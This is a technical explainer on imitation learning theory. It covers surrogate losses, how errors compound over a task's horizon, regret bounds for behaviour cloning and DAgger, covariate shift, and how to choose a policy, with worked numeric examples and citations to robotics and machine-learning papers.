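# Learning from a teacher whose objective is hidden: when minimising a surrogate loss gives near-optimal behaviour

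## What does the learner minimise when it cannot see the teacher's objective?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a learner acquires a skill from a teacher instead of from a programmed goal. The teacher may be a person, a program or another model, and its feedback may be example actions, corrections, scores or choices between alternatives. Engineers use the approach for robot arms and self-driving cars, and developers of language models use it for distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce the output of a larger one. The learner often has no direct access to the teacher's objective, so training adjusts it to minimise a surrogate loss, which engineers can compute from the feedback, in the hope that the learner will then also do well on the teacher's objective.

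### A push on a robot arm

Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, describe a robot arm that carries a mug of coffee from the top of a cabinet down to a table while a person sits nearby. If the arm tilts the mug so far that coffee spills, or carries it higher than the person likes, the person pushes the arm. A conventional controller treats the push as a disturbance, so the arm gives way and then returns to its planned path once the person lets go. Losey and colleagues instead treat the push as evidence about what the person wants. In their model, the person's reward function is a weighted sum of features such as the mug's tilt and its distance from the table. Only the person knows the weights, θ, which can differ between users and from one day to the next.

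The robot's software has to work with an estimate of θ. After a push, it guesses the path the person intended by bending the planned path in the direction of the force. It then adds up each feature along both paths. A feature with a higher total on the intended path gains weight in proportion to the difference, and the software plans the rest of the motion with the new weights. This rule chooses the weights that maximise how much higher the intended path scores than the original, minus a penalty for straying far from the initial estimate. The software can compute that margin from the push, but it cannot compute how well the remaining motion suits the person.

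### Costs, policies and the true objective

A state s describes the situation at one moment, such as the positions and velocities of the arm's joints, and an action a is what the learner does in that state. A policy π is a rule that assigns each state an action or a probability for each action. An episode is one run of the task and lasts T steps, where T is the horizon.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, build the true objective from single steps. The immediate cost C(s,a) is the expected true cost of one action in one state, on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaging it over the actions the policy might take gives C_π(s). If a policy spills coffee, at a cost of 1, with probability 0.1 in some state and otherwise costs nothing there, then C_π(s) is 0.1. The state distribution d_π records how often each state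 occurs over the T steps when π acts. The true objective is then

J(π) = T × (the average of C_π(s) over states drawn from d_π).

With a horizon of 200 steps and an average immediate cost of 0.02, J is 4. A lower J is better. Where a source uses rewards instead, the cost is the negative of the reward.

In this formula, the policy determines both the cost in each state and which states occur. For example, a robot that tilts the mug early may spend the rest of the episode with a tilted mug. This influence over states makes the problem harder than ordinary supervised learning, where the model's predictions don't change the examples. Ross and colleagues assume that nobody can calculate d_π for a complex system, so the only way to sample from it is to run the policy. The cost-to-go is the expected total cost from a given state and action onward, so it includes the later effects of a single choice.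 It depends on which policy acts afterwards.

### The surrogate and the assumption behind it

In *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics*, a survey of methods that keep a teacher in the training loop, Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2022) use a general formulation that represents the teacher as a feedback function H. H takes the states and actions so far and returns the teacher's information, along with a marker for whether the teacher gave any at that step. The information can be anything that can improve the policy. For simplicity, they hold H fixed, although people may revise their idea of a task while they teach it.

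Celemin and colleagues observe that the objective J commonly exists only "implicitly inside the teacher's mind", so the learner minimises an observable surrogate L(π,H) instead. They assume that minimising L indirectly minimises J, or at least leads to near-optimal solutions. They do not derive this assumption or attach any condition to it about the feedback, the loss or the available policies. The whole method depends on the assumption except where the true objective is available, in which case L and J are the same function and the assumption holds trivially.

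Since J is a sum of immediate costs, the survey builds the surrogate in the same way. A per-step loss ℓ(s, a, H(s,a)), which depends on the state, the action and the teacher's feedback on them, takes the place of C(s,a). Averaging over the policy's actions gives ℓ_π(s), and summing over the episode gives

L(π,H) = the sum over all steps t of the average of ℓ_π(s) over the states that π reaches at step t.

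This is the accumulated surrogate loss. It is summed over the states the learner itself visits, so an early action affects the loss through both its own mismatch with the feedback and the states it leads to. The formulation is still in use, and *From Action Labels to Sets* (Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2026) starts from an equivalent expression.

The assumption would hold if ℓ_π(s) were at least as large as C_π(s) in every state, because a small L would then force J to be small too. But C is hidden, so nobody can check that inequality state by state. The problem is also circular, because the states in the sum come from the policy that training has yet to find. Celemin and colleagues compare this to the chicken and the egg, and the interactive methods in their survey deal with it by alternating between running the learner and retraining it.

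### What the teacher supplies, and the loss it suggests

Celemin and colleagues sort feedback by whether it evaluates behaviour or shows how to do the task, and by whether it is absolute or relative. Relative feedback, such as "a bit slower", takes less mental effort to give than absolute feedback but carries less information. The table lists the common kinds of feedback with a typical loss for each.

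| Feedback | What the teacher supplies | Typical loss | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Actions from the teacher's own run of the task | Negative log-probability of the teacher's action under the policy, or squared distance from it | What to do in states the teacher never reached |
| Absolute correction | The right action in a state the learner reached | As for a demonstration | What to do in states without a correction |
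| Relative correction | A direction in which to change the action | Squared distance from the learner's action, moved a small step that way | How far to go |
| Evaluation | A score for an action or a whole run | Squared error between predicted and actual score | What would have been better |
| Comparison | The better of two runs | Cross-entropy between predicted and actual choice | How good either run is in absolute terms |

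For evaluations and comparisons, the prediction usually comes from a reward model, a function that engineers fit to human judgements and then use as the reward in training.

Behaviour cloning, the simplest use of demonstrations, is supervised learning of the teacher's actions on states the teacher visited. It uses the per-step loss from the formula above but averages it over the teacher's states instead of the learner's, so the learner does not need to act during training. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, gives the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions as the standard loss for probabilistic policies, but warns that a low imitation error does not guarantee success once the policy runs on its own.

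A learner can fit the same feedback with different losses. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, fit reward models to six kinds of simulated feedback. They use squared error for ratings and cross-entropy for comparisons, and they turn each demonstration into a comparison by treating the demonstrated run as preferred to a run of random behaviour. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, note that most earlier work treats a physical correction either as a new demonstration or as a preference for the corrected motion over the original. They also use the moment when the person chose to step in, and find that it helps to infer the person's goal early in the correction but adds little to finer estimates of the task's constraints.

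Choosing a loss means guessing how the teacher produces feedback. In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) make these guesses explicit by specifying how probable feedback of each kind is under a given reward function. In their model, the probability that a demonstrator picks an action rises exponentially with the action's long-term value, while a supervisor becomes more likely to press the stop button as suboptimal actions accumulate. They argue that any single kind of feedback can leave parts of the reward undetermined, so two very different objectives may fit the same data equally well. Collecting more data of the same kind may not show which objective the teacher holds.

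### As good as the teacher, or as good as possible

A policy's regret is how much worse it does on the true objective than some named policy. A near-optimal policy has small regret, so the term means little unless the comparison is named. Suppose the true objective, which is to be minimised, totals 2 for the best possible policy, 5 for the teacher and 6 for the learner. The learner's regret is 1 against the teacher and 4 against the best policy. The difference of 3 is the teacher's own regret, and copying the teacher more exactly would not remove it.

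Most guarantees in imitation learning compare the learner with the teacher. Ross and colleagues give bounds of the form J(π) ≤ J(π*) plus an error term, where π* is the expert's policy, though elsewhere the symbol often denotes the optimal one. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, define success as an expected return within ε of the expert's, with probability at least 1 − δ, for a learner that never observes a reward. Celemin and colleagues' phrase "near-optimal solutions" refers to J itself, which makes it a stronger claim. For losses that measure agreement with the teacher's actions, that claim can be true only if the teacher is already close to optimal, because a policy that perfectly minimises such a loss copies the teacher.

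Other kinds of feedback can let the learner outperform its teacher, which makes its regret against the teacher negative. Celemin and colleagues describe experiments with relative corrections in which robots ended up better at the task than the people who trained them, some of whom could not perform it at all. A coach can likewise improve a player's kick without being able to kick as well.

A learner may also be unable to match the teacher. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) compares such a learner with the best policy it can carry out. This is often the fairest standard for a physical robot, but it does not measure how far that policy falls short of the teacher.

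### Where the assumption can break

A low surrogate loss may not lead to a low true cost if the loss bears little relation to the cost, the loss is measured on the wrong states, the policy class is limited, or the teacher is flawed.

When a robot learns to move a bottle, a reasonable loss can track the wrong thing. The gripper has to line up precisely with the mouth of the bottle, but afterwards it can take many paths through the air, so the average squared error over the whole motion consists largely of harmless differences between those paths. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Interval MSE*, compared this error with the success rates of 27 simulated robot policies and found a rank correlation of −0.61, where −1 would mean that lower error always went with higher success. When they counted only the critical moments and allowed for small differences in timing, the correlation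 strengthened to −0.87. Among five policies that differed only in the amount of training data, those with higher error over the whole motion tended to succeed more often, with a correlation of +0.90. Five policies is a small sample, but choosing among them by that error would have lowered the success rate by about nine percentage points.

A similar result appears with language models that work in a computer terminal. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026), the teacher whose runs were hardest to imitate, DeepSeek-V3.2, produced the best student. This is weaker evidence against the assumption, because each loss is measured on a different teacher's data, but it does rule out using training loss to choose the teacher.

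A loss can also be small on states that matter little once the learner acts. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, trained four kinds of policy to pick up a ball with a low-cost arm and measured their error on held-out demonstrations. The version with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 runs. In 96% of its runs the arm never left its resting position, a failure that cannot occur in a demonstration because the demonstrator always moves. The loss also contributed to this failure, because the recordings began with a short pause and a policy that stayed still scored well on those frames. Cutting the pause from the training data raised success from 2 of 40 runs to 34 of 70.

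Cowling measured the error over a different number of steps for different policies, which accounts for part of the reversed ranking. Two of the policies can be compared fairly. With 200 demonstrations, their errors were nearly equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but they succeeded in 38% and 73% of runs. Almost all of that gap came from runs in which the arm never started. The test covered one task on one arm, under dimmer light than in the recordings, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other robots, but the same blind spot will exist wherever the test data come only from the teacher. Even a policy that starts can drift into unfamiliar states, where small errors compound.

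The policy class matters because a problem may not be realizable, meaning that no policy available to the learner matches the teacher exactly. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues give the example of a robot that brings a peg close to a hole but cannot insert it as a person would, because it has no sense of touch. Better optimisation and more demonstrations reduce other errors but not this one. The learner must then make some mistakes, and its performance depends on how serious they are. A loss that penalises every mismatch equally does not distinguish serious mistakes from minor ones.

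Finally, the teacher's corrections can mislead the learner. A person who pushes the robot's arm towards the table may tilt the mug by accident, and the update rule described earlier would then change the weight on tilt as well. Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning, and reduce it by updating only the one feature that the person most probably meant to change. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021), a person steers one of two robot arms around an obstacle while the arms hold a grocery bag between them. Taken alone, that push brings the arms closer together and looks like a request to squeeze the bag. A loss that treats each correction as a separate event therefore misinterprets the push, even though the person has made no mistake.

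A teacher can also succeed at a task and still be a bad model for it. *Learning from an Imitable Teacher* (2026) describes a robotics competition entry in which the teacher held a peg still for 10 to 15 steps before letting go, while the student planned only 8 steps ahead. One network trained on those demonstrations scored 0 out of 240, typically because it held the peg in place until time ran out.

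## How do small errors at each step add up to total cost?

The same error rate can lead to very different total costs, depending on what happens after an error. Suppose a robot walks along a narrow ledge for T = 100 steps. Its teacher never slips and has a total cost of 0, but the robot slips with probability 0.01 at every step it takes on the ledge. If a rope pulls the robot straight back up, each slip adds a cost of 1 and has no later effect, so the expected total cost is 100 × 0.01 = 1.

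Without the rope, the first slip drops the robot to the ground, where it incurs a cost of 1 for that step and every remaining step. The first slip happens at step t with probability 0.99^(t−1) × 0.01, and the total cost is then 100 − t + 1. Multiplying each cost by its probability and summing over all 100 steps gives an expected cost of about 37.2. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) uses this sum to explain how errors compound. When slips are rare, the expected cost grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. At a slip rate of 0.001, the expected cost without a rope is 4.9 over 100 steps and 18.8 over 200. With a rope, it only doubles, from 0.1 to 0.2.

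### The performance difference lemma

In *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, Kakade and Langford (2002) proved an identity, now called the performance difference lemma, that covers both ledges. They stated it for rewards that count for less the later they arrive. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) give the version for a fixed number of steps in *How to Guide Your Learner*.

Let Q_t(s,a) be the cost-to-go from step t if the teacher takes over after action a. Q_t(s,π) averages this over the actions that π might take in s. With π for the learner and π* for the teacher, the lemma in terms of costs is

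The difference in expected total cost between the learner's policy π and the teacher's policy π*, J(π) − J(π*), is a sum over all steps t. Each term is the average of Q_t(s,π) − Q_t(s,π*) over the states s that π reaches at step t. Here Q_t(s,π) is the expected cost from step t onward of using π for one step in state s and then following π*, and Q_t(s,π*) is the expected cost of following π* from the start.

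The learner's extra cost is therefore the sum, over the states it visits, of how much its action raises the teacher's cost-to-go.

Suppose the learner acts for the first j steps and the teacher acts for the rest, and let J_j be the expected total cost. Then J_0 is the teacher's cost, J(π*), and J_T is the learner's, J(π). The difference J(π) − J(π*) is the sum of the changes J_1 − J_0, J_2 − J_1 and so on up to J_T − J_(T−1), because the intermediate terms cancel.

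Each change is the effect of handing over to the teacher one step later. In both J_t and J_(t−1), the learner acts alone for the first t − 1 steps, so the costs up to that point are equal and step t begins from the same state distribution. At step t, the learner acts in J_t and the teacher acts in J_(t−1). After that, the teacher acts in both. The change is therefore the average of Q_t(s,π) − Q_t(s,π*) over the states the learner reaches at step t. Ross and colleagues use this argument to prove one of their bounds.

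On the ledge with a rope, a slip raises the teacher's cost-to-go by 1 whenever it happens, which gives the total of 1. Without a rope, a slip at step t raises it by 100 − t + 1, because even the teacher could not climb back. Once the robot is on the ground, its actions add nothing to the sum because none of them changes the cost. The lemma therefore assigns the whole loss to the slip, and the total is again 37.2.

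The lemma is an exact equality, and some of its terms can be negative. If the learner's action leads to a lower cost than the teacher's would, the term for that action reduces the total, but a loss that counts disagreements with the teacher would still treat the action as an error.

### What a small loss guarantees

One bound does not need the lemma at all. If the surrogate loss is at least as large as the immediate cost in the states the learner visits, and averages ε over them, the definition of J gives

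J(π) ≤ Tε.

The teacher does not appear in this bound. Since costs are never negative, the learner's regret is at most Tε even against the best possible policy. The premise is therefore hard to satisfy. For example, if the best policy incurs a cost of 0.3 at every step, no surrogate of this kind can average less than 0.3.

Counting disagreements with the teacher often fails to meet the premise. Suppose the robot without a rope still chooses the teacher's action at 99% of steps after it has fallen. Its disagreement rate over the states it visits is 0.01, so Tε would be 1, but its true cost is 37.2. The loss is smaller than the cost because every step on the ground has a cost of 1, even when the robot agrees with the teacher. A loss that assigned 1 to every step on the ground would average 0.372 and give the correct total.

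The lemma shows what a count of disagreements can guarantee. Where the learner takes the teacher's action, its term in the sum is zero. Where it takes another action, the term is at most u, the recoverability, which is the most that one departure from the teacher's action can add to total cost if the teacher then takes over. Formally, Q_t(s,a) − Q_t(s,π*) ≤ u for every action, at every step and in every state the learner can reach. If the learner disagrees with the teacher with average probability ε over its own states, then, as Ross and colleagues prove,

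J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε.

With a rope, u is 1 and the bound equals the true cost. Without one, u and the bound are both 100, which is no help because 100 steps can never cost more than 100.

Many tasks lie between these extremes. Ross and colleagues point out that u is at most 1 if the true cost is itself disagreement with the teacher, because a teacher who takes over cannot disagree with itself. They also consider tasks in which the teacher's behaviour gradually erases the effect of its starting state. If that effect is multiplied by e^(−δ) at each step, the extra costs form a geometric series, and u is of order 1/(1 − e^(−δ)). For δ = 0.1 this is about 10.5, however long the task lasts.

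Behaviour cloning makes the loss small on the teacher's states, which is a weaker condition. For this case Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound that grows with the square of the horizon. If the learner disagrees with the teacher with average probability ε over the states the teacher visits, then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

The lemma holds for any two policies, so the learner and teacher can swap roles in it. The average then runs over the teacher's states, and each term measures how much the learner's action raises the learner's own cost-to-go compared with the teacher's action. Terms where the two agree are again zero. A disagreement at step t adds at most 1 for each of the T − t + 1 steps left, and so at most T. The expected number of disagreements over the episode is Tε, so the total is at most T²ε. This bound is informative only when ε is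 below 1/T, because J never exceeds T.

The two regret bounds measure ε on different states, so uTε is not always the smaller one when u is small. If the robot chose wrongly at every step while on the ground, its disagreement rate would still be 0.01 on the teacher's states but 0.372 on its own. A low error rate on demonstrations doesn't rule out a high one on the robot's own states, because the teacher never falls.

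Kakade and Langford found a related mismatch when they compared a policy with the best possible policy instead of a teacher. The gap in performance depends on the states that the best policy visits. A policy may have little left to improve in the states it usually reaches and still be far from optimal, because the best policy mostly visits other states.

### Is the quadratic bound too pessimistic?

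The quadratic bound on cost for a given error rate cannot be improved in general. Ross and colleagues cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen in which a model learns to predict each item of a sequence from the correct previous item but at test time receives its own previous prediction. With an error rate of 0.01 and a sequence of 100 items, his formula gives about 29 expected mistakes, compared with 1 if the model always received the correct previous item.

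In an example by Ross and Bagnell, the learner's total cost is (1 − εT)J(π*) + T²ε. A learner would incur this cost if it went wrong at the first step with probability εT and then had a cost of 1 at every step. If the teacher's own cost is zero, the regret equals the bound. On the ledge without a rope, the total cost is only about half the bound when slips are rare, because slips occur throughout the walk and late ones leave few steps that add cost.

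Errors also compound outside constructed examples. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a program that learned to steer a car in a video game from a person's driving. The car failed three or four times per lap on average, and no amount of additional training data brought that number close to zero. Once a small error had moved the car towards the edge of the road, the images no longer resembled most of the training data, and further errors became more likely. A linear rule was adequate for the task, and the error on held-out data was close to the training error, so overfitting did not cause the failures.

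Bagnell suggests reading T as an effective horizon, the time over which one mistake can propagate, rather than as the number of decisions. On that reading, errors need not compound much in a long task made of short, independent parts.

The constructed examples also don't establish how well a learner can do with a given amount of data. Rajaraman and colleagues showed that behaviour cloning has zero regret on Ross and Bagnell's example after a single demonstration. The example proves that a policy with error rate ε can have a very high total cost, but a learner that copies what it has seen would never choose that policy.

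### How many demonstrations a learner needs

Rajaraman and colleagues therefore asked how regret depends on the number of demonstrations, N. They considered tasks with a finite number of states, K, and focused mostly on teachers that always take the same action in a given state at a given step. The learner may use a different rule at each step. It does not observe costs or the probabilities with which actions lead to new states.

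If the teacher is deterministic, behaviour cloning can copy it exactly in any state that a demonstration reached at that step. It errs only in the other states, and the teacher's expected probability of being in one of them is at most about K/N. Substituting K/N for ε in the quadratic bound gives an expected regret of at most about KT²/N. If the teacher is stochastic, the bound has an extra factor of log N.

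Rajaraman and colleagues then proved that no learner can improve on KT²/N by more than a constant factor in every task. They constructed a task with one bad state, where the learner earns nothing for the rest of the episode. In every other state, the teacher's action leads to a new state drawn at random, and any other action leads to the bad state. Most states are so rare that N demonstrations are likely to miss many of them. At each step, the learner therefore has a chance of about K/N of reaching a state that no demonstration covered, where it has to guess. A wrong guess sends it to the bad state.

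In this task, even letting the learner act during training and ask the teacher what to do does not help. If the learner departs from the teacher's advice, it falls into the bad state and learns nothing useful for the rest of the episode. The best it can do is follow the advice throughout, which produces an ordinary demonstration. This result describes the worst case, and Rajaraman and colleagues caution that behaviour cloning may still do worse than other methods on tasks with more structure.

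Recoverability is one such structure. *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*, a 2021 follow-up by Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, proves that a learner that can query the teacher achieves a regret of about uKT/N, and that no learner can do better in general, apart from logarithmic factors. Such a learner can measure how often it disagrees with the teacher in the states it visits itself and reduce that rate to about K/N, so the uTε bound applies.

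A learner that has only demonstrations gains nothing from recoverability in the worst case, because the demonstrations may never show how the teacher recovers. Rajaraman and colleagues proved this by adding one action that leads out of the bad state. The teacher knows this action, so u can be as low as 1, but it never enters the bad state and so never demonstrates the escape. If there are at least T actions to choose from, a learner that falls in has a substantial chance of not finding the right one before the episode ends. The lower bound is again about KT²/N.

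The table applies these rates to a task with 50 states and 100 steps. The last column gives the number of episodes at which each formula gives a regret of 1. The formulas leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so only the ratios between rows are meaningful.

| What the learner can use | Recoverability | Regret, worst case | Episodes for a regret of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | u = T | KT²/N | 500,000 |
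| Demonstrations | u = 1 | KT²/N | 500,000 |
| Queries during its own runs | u = T | KT²/N | 500,000 |
| Queries during its own runs | u = 1 | uKT/N | 5,000 |
| Demonstrations and known dynamics | u = T | KT^(3/2)/N | 50,000 |

The last row concerns a learner that knows how actions change the state, for example because it has an accurate simulator. It can plan how to recover from a mistake even if it has never seen the teacher do so. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) proves that T^(3/2) is the best possible dependence on the horizon in this setting. It also shows that assuming the teacher is optimal can lower the regret further if the dynamics are known, but does not improve the worst case if they are unknown.

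The quadratic rate for demonstrations also depends on treating every step as a separate learning problem. Rajaraman and colleagues consider a teacher that uses the same linear rule, with d parameters, at every step. Each demonstration then supplies T examples of one rule, and the regret is about dT/N instead of dT²/N. A run on which the learner would have matched every action of the teacher adds no regret, and any other run adds at most T, so the regret is at most T times the probability of at least one mismatch in a run. Later work on log loss extends this idea to bounds that do not grow with T.

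### Which premises engineers can check

Engineers can estimate the error rate on the teacher's states from held-out demonstrations. To estimate it on the learner's states, they have to run the learner and ask the teacher what it would have done in the states the learner reaches, as interactive methods such as DAgger do during training. This takes more of the teacher's time and may be dangerous with a real car, but engineers don't need to know the true cost to do it. Counting disagreements only makes sense for discrete actions, since two steering angles almost never match exactly.

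The premise behind Tε does require that knowledge, unless the aim is only to reproduce the teacher's choices. In that case, the true cost is the number of disagreements with the teacher.

All three bounds also assume that the immediate cost lies between 0 and 1, so interpreting a bound's value in practice requires knowing the worst possible cost. If the worst outcome is a collision, and it is 1,000 times as bad as a spilled drink, then a collision has a cost of 1 and a spill has a cost of 0.001. A regret bound of 0.5 then permits the equivalent of 500 spills, or an even chance of a collision.

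Recoverability depends on the teacher's cost-to-go, which is also hidden, but timing the teacher's recovery from a mistake gives an upper bound. Engineers can introduce a mistake, let the teacher take over, and count the steps until the teacher is back in the situation it would otherwise have been in. If that takes 5 steps, the mistake added at most 5 to the total, whatever the cost function is, as long as no step costs more than 1. However, the test covers only the mistakes that someone tries, and u has to hold for every action in every state the learner can reach. One irreversible action is enough to make u as large as the remaining horizon. Liu and colleagues warn that recoverability often fails for this reason in tasks where some errors are very costly.

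They also show that the regret bound can stay low despite a few severe mistakes if the teacher steps in at the right moments. Their method gives the teacher control whenever the learner's action would raise the teacher's cost-to-go by more than a threshold p. The regret is then at most pT + δεT², where δ is the share of steps at which this happens and ε is the learner's remaining error rate on the states where the teacher stepped in. With T = 100, ε = 0.01, p = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 2 + 5 = 7, compared with 100 from the quadratic bound. The teacher would have to know its own cost-to-go for each action to apply the rule exactly, so their practical version uses a criterion computed from the teacher's actions instead.

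## On whose states must the loss be small?

The uTε bound requires a low disagreement rate on the states the learner visits, but behaviour cloning lowers the rate on those the teacher visits. Cheng, Yan and colleagues (2018), in *Accelerating Imitation Learning with Predictive Models*, distinguish the two cases by defining F(π′, π) as the average surrogate loss of π over the states π′ visits. Behaviour cloning minimises F(π*, π), where π* is the teacher's policy, while the learner's cost depends on F(π, π).

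Minimising F(π*, π) is ordinary supervised learning, but minimising F(π, π) is circular, because the right training states depend on the finished policy. Ross and colleagues add that F(π, π) can be non-convex even if the loss in each state is convex in π, so local descent may stop at a poor solution.

### Covariate shift

Covariate shift is a mismatch between the inputs a model is trained on and the inputs it receives in use. In imitation learning, the learner's own actions cause the mismatch by leading it into states that the teacher rarely or never visited, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains.

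*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that learns to stop at a yellow light. In recordings of human drivers, the previous action almost always predicts the next one, so a policy that repeats the previous action has a low error on held-out recordings. On the road, however, the previous action is the policy's own, so if the car brakes once by mistake, it keeps braking.

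Earlier work attributed such failures to causal confusion, in which a model mistakes something that accompanies the teacher's action for its cause. Spencer and colleagues disagree. The data in those experiments included every relevant variable, so cloning would find the right rule if it had unlimited data on every situation and a policy class that contains the teacher. They blame limited data and limited policy classes instead, and propose to measure the shift in states and correct for it directly.

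### How DAgger collects its data

Ross and Bagnell had already proposed forward training, which avoids this circularity by using a separate policy for each step. The states at step 1 don't depend on any policy, so engineers can train the first policy on them. Running that policy produces the states for training the second, and so on. Each policy trains on the states it will encounter, but a task of 1,000 steps needs 1,000 policies, and the system can't be used until all of them are trained.

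DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, trains a single policy for all steps. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. The teacher performs the task, and engineers train a first policy on the recorded states and actions.
2. The learner performs the task with its current policy. The teacher names the action it would have taken in each state the learner reaches, but the learner's own actions determine which state comes next.
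3. Engineers add these labelled states to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole set.
4. After N rounds of steps 2 and 3, they keep the policy that does best in validation.

If a car drifts towards the edge of the road in one round, the data for the next round show how the teacher would steer back from there. The teacher may also take control at a random fraction of steps while the learner is collecting data. This can help early on, when a poor policy might spend its time in states that a better one would never reach. For the theory to hold, the average of this fraction over all rounds must approach zero as the number of rounds grows.

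### From low online regret to a low loss on the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues analyse DAgger as a problem in online learning, where a learner commits to a choice in each round before finding out that round's loss function. If the learner uses policy π_i in round i, they define that round's loss function as F(π_i, π), which scores any policy π on the states that π_i visited. The learner's own loss in that round is F(π_i, π_i), the quantity that was hard to minimise directly.

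Online regret is the learner's total loss over all rounds minus the total for the best single policy in hindsight. It concerns the surrogate loss and compares the learner with a policy from its own class, whereas regret on the true objective compares total costs. Let γ_N be the online regret divided by N. The class error ε_N is the average loss of that best single policy over the same N rounds. By definition,

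average of F(π_i, π_i) over the N rounds = ε_N + γ_N.

The best policy in the sequence has a loss no higher than the average, so at least one policy has a loss of at most ε_N + γ_N on its own states, even though training never optimised F(π, π) directly.

A method is no-regret if γ_N tends to zero as the number of rounds N grows. DAgger is no-regret if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as steeply as some fixed parabola. In each round, DAgger chooses the policy that best fits the data from all earlier rounds. Round n supplies only about 1/n of the data, so it changes the policy by an amount of order 1/n. Adding up these changes gives a total online regret of order log N, and an average of order (log N)/N.

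If the surrogate loss is at least as large as the disagreement rate, the uTε bound now gives, for the best policy π in the sequence,

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uT(ε_N + γ_N).

With T = 100, u = 5, ε_N = 0.01 and γ_N = 0.002, the regret on the true objective is at most uTε_N + uTγ_N = 5 + 1 = 6. More rounds can remove the second term but not the first.

The proof requires many rounds. With unlimited runs in each round, it takes about uT rounds, or 500 in this example, to reduce the contribution of γ_N to a constant. With a fixed number of runs per round, the theorem requires about u²T² rounds, or 250,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

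### The experiments of 2011

In practice, DAgger needed far fewer rounds. Ross and colleagues first tested it on Super Tux Kart, a 3D racing game, using a track floating in space that the kart can fall off. A person supplied the correct joystick positions, and a linear rule set the steering five times a second from a 25 × 19 pixel version of the screen. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. After 5 rounds the kart almost never fell, and after 15 it never did. Extra demonstrations again did not help behaviour cloning, because the laps were very similar and did not show how to recover. With SMILe, an earlier method that adds a new policy to a random mixture in each round, the kart still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

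The second test was Super Mario Bros., with randomly generated stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. The teacher was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly. The learner used four linear classifiers, one for each button, and received 5,000 new examples per round for 20 rounds. With DAgger, Mario covered 2,980 units per stage on average when the teacher acted only in the first round, and 3,030 when the teacher's share of control halved every round. Under behaviour cloning, Mario often got stuck against obstacles, because the planner always jumped from some distance away and the demonstrations never showed what to do right next to one. Mario also got stuck in DAgger's early rounds, but the planner labelled those moments, and later policies learned from the labels how to get free.

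The third test was handwriting recognition on about 6,600 words, where the learner reads letters from left to right and uses its guess for each letter to help predict the next. A classifier that read each letter separately got 82% right. Training with the correct previous letter as an extra input raised accuracy to 83.6%, and DAgger raised it to 85.5%. The gain is small, but the policy influences only a small part of its next input.

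These results come from linear models, and only the kart test used a human teacher. The planner in the Mario test labelled about 100,000 states, far more than most people would be willing to label.

### Which policy in the sequence to keep

The theorem bounds the average loss of the policies in the sequence, and therefore the loss of the best one, but not necessarily that of the last. Ross and colleagues note that the guarantee also holds for a learner that picks one of the N policies at random at the start of an episode and uses it throughout, since its expected loss equals the average. Finding the best policy takes extra test runs. Cheng and Boots (*Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning*, 2018) point out that with a fixed number of runs per round, this selection adds an error that doesn't shrink with more rounds.

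Many practitioners therefore keep the last policy, since it has trained on the most data. However, those data come from states that earlier policies visited, and Cheng and Boots show with a two-step task that the last policy can perform very badly. The state starts at 0, and a first action of x moves it to 10x. The cost at the second step is the squared difference between the action and the state, and the teacher always chooses an action equal to the state. The learner cannot react to the state and has to use the same number x at both steps. Choosing x = 0 is optimal, because the state stays at 0 and the cost is zero.

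Suppose the first policy is slightly off, with x = 1. The state moves to 10, the teacher recommends 10, and the next policy is x = 10. That policy moves the state to 100. The best fit to the recommendations 10 and 100 is their average, so the third policy is 55, and the fourth is 220. The true cost, 81x², rises from 81 to 8,100, then to 245,025 and then to about 3.9 million. Every policy fits the accumulated data as well as the class allows, but each one is worse than the one before.

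If the first action moved the state to only half of x, the same procedure would give 1, 0.5, 0.375 and 0.3125, and eventually settle at 0. Cheng and Boots capture the difference with a stability constant κ, which is 10 in the first version and 0.5 in the second. κ measures how strongly a change of policy changes the loss function through the states, relative to the curvature of the loss. When κ is below 1, the policies converge, and the last policy's loss exceeds the class error on its own states by at most a constant times N^(2(κ−1)). For κ = 0.5 this bound falls as 1/N, but for κ = 0.9 reducing it by a factor of ten takes 100,000 times as many rounds. κ depends on the task's dynamics, which the learner usually does not know.

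*Dynamic Regret Convergence Analysis and an Adaptive Regularization Algorithm* (2018) also concludes from this result that, when κ is below 1, the average gap between each policy and the best available policy for that round's states tends to zero.

Engineers can stabilise an unstable problem by giving the teacher's demonstrations a fixed extra weight w in every round. The weight must exceed κ − 1, and it multiplies the class error in the bound by at most 1 + w. Letting the teacher keep control at some fraction of steps also helps in theory, but the condition Cheng and Boots derive is very demanding. With κ = 2 and T = 100, the teacher would have to act at more than 99.3% of steps.

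### Three regimes of covariate shift

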